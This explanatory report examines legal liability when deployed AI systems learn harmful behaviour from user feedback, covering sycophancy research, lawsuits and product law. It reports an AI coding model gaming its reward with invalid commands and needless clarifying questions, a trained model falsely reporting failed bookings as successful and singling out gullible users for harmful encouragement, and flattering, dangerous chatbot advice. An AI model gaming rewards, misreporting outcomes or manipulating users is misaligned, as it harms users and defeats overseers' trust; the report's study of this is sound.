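# Who Is Responsible When a Deployed AI System Learns Harmful Behaviour from Its Users

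## How deployed AI systems learn from users, and the legal terms needed to judge them

Many AI systems keep changing after release. The maker of a chatbot collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trains the next version on them. A chatbot may also keep notes on a person and answer that person differently the following week. Learning after release means any change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its use, whether that use changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or only its stored memory. These changes are mostly improvements, but users sometimes reward pleasant answers that are wrong. The system then gives more answers like them, and someone who acts on one can be harmed.

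When a deployed AI system learns harmful behaviour from its users, the developer, the deployer and the users have all contributed to the harm. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how it learns. The deployer is the business or professional that uses the system with customers, patients or staff, and is often the same firm as the developer. Users supply feedback, both explicit (ratings, corrections) and implicit (continued use, clicks, asking for an answer again). *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) describes how the European Union's draft rules, then still under negotiation, assigned each duty to the party best placed to deal with the risk. Developers would manage the risks that arise in development, and professional users would follow the instructions. That division is harder to apply when a system learns after release, because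 development continues after the sale and the people using the system supply part of the material it learns from.

The difficulty is older than chatbots. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, wrote about public policy for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward. They distinguished three types of feedback:

- **Control feedback** leaves the system's rule alone. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off.
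- **Behavioural feedback** changes the rule. A smart thermostat checks how well it has kept the room steady and adjusts how quickly it turns the furnace on.
- **Exogenous feedback** passes through the world outside. Video makers notice what a recommender favours, produce more outrage, and so alter the material that the recommender works with.

Their example of the legal problem was a YouTube viewer who starts watching violent extremist videos, after which the recommender learns to show the viewer little else. They thought responsibility was hard to establish when users' own conduct helps train the system. They had recommenders, vehicles and power grids in mind, but the distinction between a fixed rule that reacts and a rule that changes is just as useful for language models.

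### Five ways use changes behaviour

**Pooled ratings** from users feed the next training run. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training steps for ChatGPT. Developers first train a base model on examples of good answers. The model then writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

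A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating does not change the model by itself. The developer decides whether to count it and how heavily, tests the result and releases it. Users control only whether their conversations are used for training, and that control is incomplete. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, consumer conversations may train its models unless the user opts out, and a user who has opted out but still rates an answer may share the entire conversation for training. OpenAI does not train on business data by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar default for commercial customers, with an exception for rated conversations, which the company stores for up to five years. The owner of an organisation's account can switch the rating button off. Anthropic also unlinks ratings from the identity of the user and customer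 before using them, which protects privacy but would presumably make it harder to find out later whose ratings influenced the model.

The effect reaches everyone who gets the new version, including people who never rated anything. The developer can undo it with a rollback, which returns the deployed system to an earlier version. OpenAI's full rollback in 2025 took about 24 hours, but it could not reverse the effects of advice that people had already followed.

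**Frequent retraining on live interactions** runs the same loop much faster. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year. In September 2025, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reported training on a fixed set of real conversations and still treated a continually updating deployed model as a next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one in commercial use, the software company Cursor's coding model, Composer. Daily Dose of Data Science, a machine-learning teaching site, dates that account to March 2026. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, checks the result against its test suites and releases it.

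The model improved modestly, with its edits surviving in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. The faults are more instructive for a court. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. The engineers caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the scoring. No user had asked for either behaviour. Both resulted from how the developer turned users' reactions into rewards, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that "the users taught it".

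The developer has almost all the control here, and each version affects everyone who uses it. The developer can restore an earlier version if it has kept one, but when there are several releases a day, someone first has to work out which one introduced the fault.

**Memory kept for one user** is information that the system stores about a person and uses when answering that person later, without changing the model's weights. ChatGPT has had such a feature since April 2024, at first mostly for things that users explicitly asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes the newer method, a background process that reads across many conversations and keeps an up-to-date picture of the user. OpenAI built it for hundreds of millions of users, but each user's memory affects only that user's answers.

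Users can read a summary of ChatGPT's memory, correct it, delete items or turn memory off, but it is not entirely clear who controls what the system remembers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports a study of 2,050 memory entries, most of which ChatGPT initiated without a request from the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that the list of sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, which is short compared with the time it takes to bring a lawsuit.

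A deployer, such as a clinic, can also decide whether to turn on a system's memory. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory is off until an administrator makes it available. OpenAI tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using it, because its health-privacy contract with them does not cover the feature.

**Adaptation within a single conversation** is the most familiar of the five, and any chatbot that can use earlier messages does it. For example, a user complains that an answer was too long, and the next one is shorter. The user directs the change, which affects nobody else and normally ends with the conversation. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the model's context.

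A model can, however, be trained to retain what it learns from a conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that trains a model towards the answer it would have given if it had already been shown the user's next message. Training on real conversations in this way improved results on standard tests of instruction-following. If a patient writes, "My doctor has told me to stop this drug," that corrects the assistant for that patient, but a model that learned the correction for everybody would be dangerous. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* addresses this problem, since one message may support several changes that hold only under certain conditions, or no lasting change at all.

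**A customer's own fine-tuning** is when a business trains an existing model further on data it chooses. The original developer controls the starting model. The changes reach the business's own users, and the business can undo them by going back to the unmodified model. OpenAI trains on business customers' fine-tuning data only if they agree, so what one customer teaches its copy does not ordinarily spread to the rest. Some businesses do much more training, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A firm that does this much training and sells the result under its own name counts as a developer in this report, even if it started from another company's model.

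All five are therefore in commercial use, though the evidence is uneven. Pooled ratings and memory are used in products with very many users, but the evidence for retraining every few hours comes from one company, in a field where people find out quickly whether the product worked. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas feedback in medicine takes longer.

### The health assistant case

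The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer sells a health assistant to clinics and offers it directly to patients. The developer retrains the assistant every week on users' ratings. At release, the assistant endorsed stopping a prescribed drug in 2 of every 10,000 conversations about medication. After eight weekly updates, it does so in 8 of every 10,000. The assistant has 1,000,000 conversations about medication a month, 1 endorsement in 100 leads to an injury, and each injury costs $200,000.

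| Per month | At release | After eight updates | Added by the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements of stopping a drug | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| Injuries | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Cost of the injuries | $400,000 | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |

Ratings could plausibly cause this change. A patient who is tired of side effects may like an assistant that agrees with her, and she rates the answer minutes after reading it, long before any injury shows. The change is also easy to miss. In a test of 1,000 medication conversations, the developer should expect an average of 0.2 endorsements from the release version and 0.8 from the version after eight updates. Even for the later version, there would be no endorsements in about 45% of such tests.

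Real products have moved closer to these facts. When OpenAI launched its health feature in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November 2026, OpenAI may use conversations that refer to a user's connected medical records to improve models, depending on the user's settings, but it does not train foundation models on the synced records themselves. By default, it also excludes conversations in its workspaces for healthcare organisations from that training. A clinic whose conversations are excluded could still receive a model shaped by other people's ratings.

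### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. A claim against the developer of the health assistant would be about testing and monitoring, and a claim against a clinic would be about how it chose and supervised the tool.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to show a lack of care, but in product law they must usually still prove that the product had a defect. American law recognises three kinds of defect.

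A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however much care the maker took. The textbook example is a single cracked glass bottle.

A design defect is a flaw in the intended design itself, so every unit has it. Courts judge it by weighing the design's risks against its benefits or by asking what consumers expect. The health assistant's problem is hard to classify as either a design defect or a manufacturing defect, because the weekly training ran exactly as planned but produced advice that nobody had planned.

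A product has a warning defect if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk, even if it is well designed and well made. For the health assistant, another question is whether a warning written at release is still adequate after eight updates.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a civil case it normally rests on the person suing, who must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. An injured patient may have a transcript of one conversation, while the developer has the weekly versions, the ratings and the test results. Of the eight people injured in a month after the updates, about two would also have been injured under the release version, but no one could tell from the transcripts which ones they were.

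## Establishing that user feedback caused the behaviour

To connect one patient's injury to the developer's training, an expert first has to show that the updates made the bad advice more common. The expert then has to determine whether users' ratings or another change in the same updates caused the increase. Developers usually change several things at once, so the effect of the ratings can be hard to isolate.

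### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring early use could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

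OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, dated 2 May, it wrote that it believed the new signal from thumbs ratings and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A model could then score slightly lower on the primary signal but higher overall if users liked its answers more.

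The checks before release looked favourable. OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like the model. But the test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and an overly agreeable model could do well on all three. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

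This is strong evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the ratings did. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that each may have contributed to the behaviour once they were combined. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but neither account reports a test of the same update without the ratings, so it is not established how much the ratings contributed.

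### Experiments on training from user feedback

Researchers can isolate the effect of user feedback by holding everything else constant. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on the ratings, had it talk to more simulated users and trained it again, until its scores stopped rising. In some conversations, a user tempted by something harmful wanted a therapy chatbot's approval. In others, a booking failed where the user couldn't see it, or the user asked for advice about a risky act or about politics.

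Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and it told people that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from details of their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

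The experiment involved no real users. The researchers described the 2% as gullible in their backgrounds, although they report that other cues worked too. The experiment shows what training on this kind of feedback can do, but not how often patients give it.

Meta ran a comparable test on real users, with a much milder result. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted "Love" reactions, which users leave by clicking a heart. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a moderate weighting and by 28% with a heavy one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weighting and 2.8% with the heavy one, because people often leave a heart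 as a conversation ends and the model had learned to end conversations. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

Unnecessary goodbyes are harmless, but this experiment is the best direct evidence that real users' feedback can roughly quadruple an unwanted behaviour. Its random assignment and otherwise identical training rule out the other explanations that remain possible for GPT-4o.

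Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this kind of training makes a model more agreeable. Take questions in which the user holds a false belief, and let *p* be the share of answers that endorsed it before training. If β is the strength of the training, then for light training:

change in *p* ≈ β × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting)

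Endorsement therefore becomes more common if answers that endorse receive more reward on average than answers that correct. With heavier training, the averages can be misleading because a few answers with very high scores may outweigh the rest. The formula is useful in litigation because an expert with access to the developer's reward model can measure this difference by scoring both kinds of answer to the same patients' questions.

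It is less certain that real raters create such a gap. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that, in feedback submitted by users of Anthropic's Claude, approval was above average for conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak general preference for agreement in three collections of human judgements. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. When a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured agreement by 23.4 points. Annotators recruited across five countries for another collection leaned slightly the other way. Raters' preference for agreement evidently depends on who they are and what they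 are rating, so a claimant needs the ratings from the product that injured her.

### Tracing the behaviour to its source

The tracing procedure has five steps. The developer usually holds most of the records.

| Step | Records needed | What remains unknown without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version and memory state at the time of harm | Transcript, version number, system prompt, settings, and the stored memory as it then stood | Which system gave the answer, and what it had stored about the patient |
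| Rerun the same prompts on earlier versions | Model weights, system prompts and settings for the release version and every update | Whether the behaviour was there at release, and which update made it more common |
| Retrain or test without the feedback signal | Ratings, other training data, reward models, the weighting of each signal, and a log of all other changes | Whether the ratings or another change was responsible |
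| Switch memory off | The stored memory and the rules for choosing what the model sees of it | Whether the patient's own history drew out the answer |
| Compare rates | The test conversations, the number of runs, the grading rules and the results | How large the increase was, and whether chance could explain it |

To compare a language model with its earlier versions, the expert has to run each prompt many times on each version. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one good answer in court proves very little. Comparing live conversations from before and after an update is also risky, because the users may have changed too. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data after May 2025, around the time of two model releases, but they declined to attribute the rise to either model. Different people might have been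 sending feedback, or users might have come to trust AI more.

A related model is a poor substitute for a version that the developer has deleted. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 models, from early training to release, to see how readily each abandoned a verdict when the user disagreed. Most of the models already gave way before the later stages of training, where developers use human preferences. A developer could fairly cite this in its defence, so the release version has to be the baseline. But which questions a model gave way on depended on its own later training. For one open model, Tülu-3 8B, using its own preceding version to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling trained from the same starting point removed 19%.

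Retraining the model without the user ratings is the most convincing way to show that they caused the behaviour, but it is also the most expensive. Each round of training by Han and colleagues used 256 high-end processors for one to two days. A court might reasonably begin with a cheaper step, as OpenAI did when its models began mentioning goblins frequently.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for that personality scored the outputs with creatures higher. This reward did not come from user feedback, but the same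 comparison would work for a reward built from user ratings.

The goblin references also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. The next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before staff found the cause, and it made them too. In the health assistant case, removing the ratings from the eighth update alone would not fairly test whether they caused the behaviour. The expert would have to start again from the release version and repeat all eight updates without the ratings or any examples produced by models the ratings had shaped.

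*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without two weeks of real usage data collected from 38 people. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly in GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. How memories are stored may also matter, since *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy from systems that extract memories than from models that reread the earlier chats.

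If the health assistant endorses stopping the drug only when memory is on, the patient's own history contributed to the answer. Other people's ratings may still have made the model more responsive to that history, so the expert should test the release version and the updated version, each with memory on and off.

Detecting a change in rare behaviour requires a large test. The expert needs about 22,000 medication conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 8 endorsements per 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for a measured fourfold increase would run from roughly 1.4 to 11 times. With 100,000 conversations for each version, it would narrow to about 2.5 to 6.5 times, which excludes a doubling.

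The injured person ordinarily has to prove that user feedback caused the behaviour. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses hypothetical accidents to examine what an expert would need to do this, mainly under European rules. In one, a school robot adapts to the children who use it and injures a child. The family would need expert help, the design documents and the operating logs to show that the adaptation had changed the robot's behaviour in a way its provider did not foresee. Even with full access to these records, the expert might find only a correlation. A court might also hesitate to infer a defect from the injury alone, because the robot's behaviour depended partly on what the children did.

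They gave learning after release less weight than opacity or unpredictability because they assumed that regulators would not allow it where it could make a product physically dangerous. That assumption looks less reliable for a chatbot that discusses medicines. But if the developer has kept the chatbot's past versions, causation may be easier to prove, because an expert can rerun a conversation thousands of times, which is impossible with a collision in a playground.

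The parties may dispute whether the company has kept these records. In July 2026 The New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI in their copyright case. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. The accusation arose in a copyright case, but an injured patient would depend on the same kind of record. Public authorities can demand more than a patient can. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI that June for records on subjects including sycophancy. A claimant without such records may have to rely on the malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, or in Europe on disclosure duties and presumptions.

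### From a higher rate to one patient's injury

After eight updates, the health assistant endorses stopping a drug four times as often as it did at release, so the release version would have produced about one injury for every four that occur now. The probability that the updates caused any given injury is (4 − 1)/4, or 75%, which is above the more-likely-than-not threshold. If the rate rises by a factor of *R*, the probability is (*R* − 1)/*R*. A doubled rate gives exactly 50%, which is not enough, and a rate 1.8 times as high gives 44%.

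American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals, though they differ on how strictly to apply it. In 1995 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit required families suing over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, to show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

If a system changes weekly, the result depends on the date of the injury. Suppose the endorsement rate grew by the same proportion with each update, which is about 19% a week.

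| Updates since release | Endorsements per 10,000 | Probability that the updates caused the injury |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 58% |
| 8 | 8.0 | 75% |

On these figures, a patient who received the advice after the fourth update would narrowly fail, but one who received the same advice a week later would succeed.

These percentages are for the updates as a whole. Suppose the expert repeats the eight updates without the ratings and the rate still reaches 5 in 10,000. The ratings then account for (8 − 5)/8 of the injuries, or 37.5%. The patient could prove that the updates probably caused her injury, but not that the ratings did. This may not matter if she can sue the developer over the updates as a whole, but it would matter if she claims that the developer was careless to train on ratings. Changes can also cause harm only in combination, as OpenAI suspected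 with GPT-4o. If removing either the ratings or a memory change would bring the rate back to 2 in 10,000, each accounts for 75% of the injuries and passes the test.

Population rates can also mislead about one person. Suppose a tenth of the medication conversations come from patients who complain of side effects, and all 600 of the additional monthly endorsements go to them, much as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment singled out the users who would reward it. If the 200 endorsements that the release version would have given are spread evenly across conversations, 20 of them fall in this group. The probability that the updates caused an endorsement is then 600/620, or 97%, for a patient who complained of side effects and zero for everyone else, although the average across all 800 endorsements is still 75%.

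The best remedy is to rerun the patient's own conversation. If the release version endorses stopping the drug in 30 of 1,000 runs and the updated version does so in 600, the probability that the update caused the endorsement she received is 95%. If the figures are 500 and 600, it is only 17%, whatever happened to other patients. However, the rerun keeps her messages fixed, and she might have replied differently to a different earlier answer.

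To prove that she relied on the answer, she must also show that she read it before she stopped the drug, and that she would have kept taking the drug if the assistant had told her to speak to her doctor. Pharmacy records and later messages to the assistant could help. A patient who had already decided to stop, and wanted only to hear that she was right, has a weaker claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trust sycophantic models more, which makes reliance plausible in general but does not prove it in her case.

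Finally, a medical expert has to show that stopping the drug caused the injury. If the patient stopped a blood thinner and had a stroke, the developer will point out that people who take blood thinners also have strokes. The expert would have to consider how long the patient had been off the drug, what kind of stroke it was and how high the patient's risk had been while taking it.

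## Deciding whether the system is a product and who made it

A patient who can prove that the updates caused her injury still needs a legal claim that fits the facts. In American law, she can sue in strict liability if the health assistant is a product, but she ordinarily has to prove negligence if it is a service. The First Amendment may defeat either claim if a court sees it as an attack on speech.

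American product law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that many state courts follow, gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Berbari and Laws write in *From Code to Courtroom* that for decades courts dismissed product claims over software because they regarded it as a service or as information. Statutes in Tennessee and Ohio still define products as tangible things, so a patient harmed by software in either state may have no strict liability claim. European Union legislation counts software as a product and has its own rules on who the manufacturer is.

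American courts have recently become less categorical about what counts as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes an approach in which judges ask whether a particular feature works like part of a product, and they have used it in cases about social media design. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a federal court in Kansas allowed a product claim over a ride-hailing app that had approved a driver whose photograph did not match his licence. Berbari and Laws explain that the court traced the harm to a function of the app, its system for checking drivers.

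### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading chatbot case concerns Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

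Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The court held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The defects she alleged were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. Her complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. The court accepted that the conversations may have been what harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

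The court also allowed the negligence claim to proceed. It held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they could control that risk. This part of the ruling would help a patient whose state limits product liability law to tangible goods.

Character.AI settled the case in January 2026, which ended it without a binding precedent, though other courts can choose to follow the ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the possibility that early wins like this one would give plaintiffs "false hope".

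### Where behaviour learned from users belongs

The health assistant's developer would argue that the patient is complaining about an idea, since nothing would have happened to her without the words that endorsed stopping the drug. Publishers have won with this argument. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and it suggested that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce its intended result.

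The patient can cite *Garcia* in reply. The court there listed the characters' mannerisms, such as "Uhm" and a simulated stutter, among the app's design choices, even though they existed only as text on a screen. The distinction between the app and its ideas therefore cannot simply be one between code and words. A more workable reading is that a claim concerns the app if it challenges a choice about how the system answers people in general, and concerns ideas if it challenges what one answer said. Training on ratings is the developer's choice about answers in general.

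This reading could apply too broadly. A newspaper editor also prints more of what readers like, and no court would call the resulting article a defective product. The patient's claim is stronger if she challenges the training process and supports her challenge by comparing versions of the system. If she has only one bad transcript and no evidence of a pattern, her case looks much more like the one about the mushrooms.

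### The cases against OpenAI

Courts may soon have to decide these questions about ChatGPT. Coverage of the litigation up to mid-October 2026 mentions no ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. The accounts of harm below are allegations.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The parents allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

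On 3 February 2026, the California judge Stephen Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, ordered the coordination of *Raine* with similar suits as Proceeding No. 5431. The proceeding's name reflects the plaintiffs' claims, but coordination only puts related cases under common management and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. There were twelve cases at the time of the order, and the plaintiffs' motion discussed eight, of which five involved wrongful death and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

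The proceeding is likely to grow. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expects them to join it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause a separate federal case in favour of a related state case. That ruling was only about procedure.

Two of the newer suits resemble the health assistant case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a couple whose daughter had epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the plaintiff alleges bad medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Neither summary mentions learning from users,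 and a plaintiff would have to investigate that separately.

States are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, in an 83-page complaint that calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with the same lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite dangerous medical advice and present the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

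The eight states' main charge may never require a ruling on whether the system is a product, because consumer protection laws generally forbid deception in selling services as well as goods. An injured patient seeking damages in strict liability cannot avoid the question this way.

### Section 230 and free speech

Even if the health assistant is a product, its developer may claim protection under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a defamatory message. A chatbot's answer is harder to describe as someone else's information. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it would not cover content ChatGPT creates (*Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Reason). Baughman takes the same view in *Defamation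 by chatbot* (2026).

A developer could argue that its model recombines text that other people wrote, and that users' ratings shaped the answer. The ratings would not help much, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. The developer's system wrote the advice, after training that the developer had designed, and the patients only clicked thumbs-up. The defence would be stronger if the assistant had only reproduced another website's page.

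Courts have said little about this directly. Stan writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but *Garcia* is weak support for this, because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was not a product. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The ABA Journal reports that the journalist had seen warnings about errors, discovered the falsehood within about an hour and a half and never published it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge applied ordinary principles of fault and damages. The firm also thinks the outcome of Section 230 disputes depends on how plaintiffs frame their claims, which gives the patient another reason to concentrate on the training process.

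The free speech defence is broader, because it could also defeat a negligence claim. In *Garcia*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organisation FIRE, criticises the court's analysis as cursory. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the result a "punt".

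The court drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social networks moderate posts. She thought a person's decision to exclude a message is expressive and that an algorithm could carry it out. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. A model trained to get high ratings is close to her second example. A developer that argues "the users taught it" therefore weakens its claim that the output expresses its views, although users could still assert a right to receive the answers.

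The defence remains open elsewhere. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

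### Who made it

Several companies may have shaped the system that answered the patient. Their usual positions in American law are as follows.

| Party | Usual position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer that keeps retraining the system | Maker of each version it releases | Another company substantially alters the system |
| Company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result as its own | Maker of the finished product | Little, though the original developer may also be liable if the defect was already in the model |
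| Clinic or other deployer that sets memory and instructions | Provider of a service that uses the product | It sells the system under its own name, or its settings amount to a substantial alteration |
| Supplier of a model or other component | Liable for defects in the component itself | It takes a substantial part in building the component into the product |

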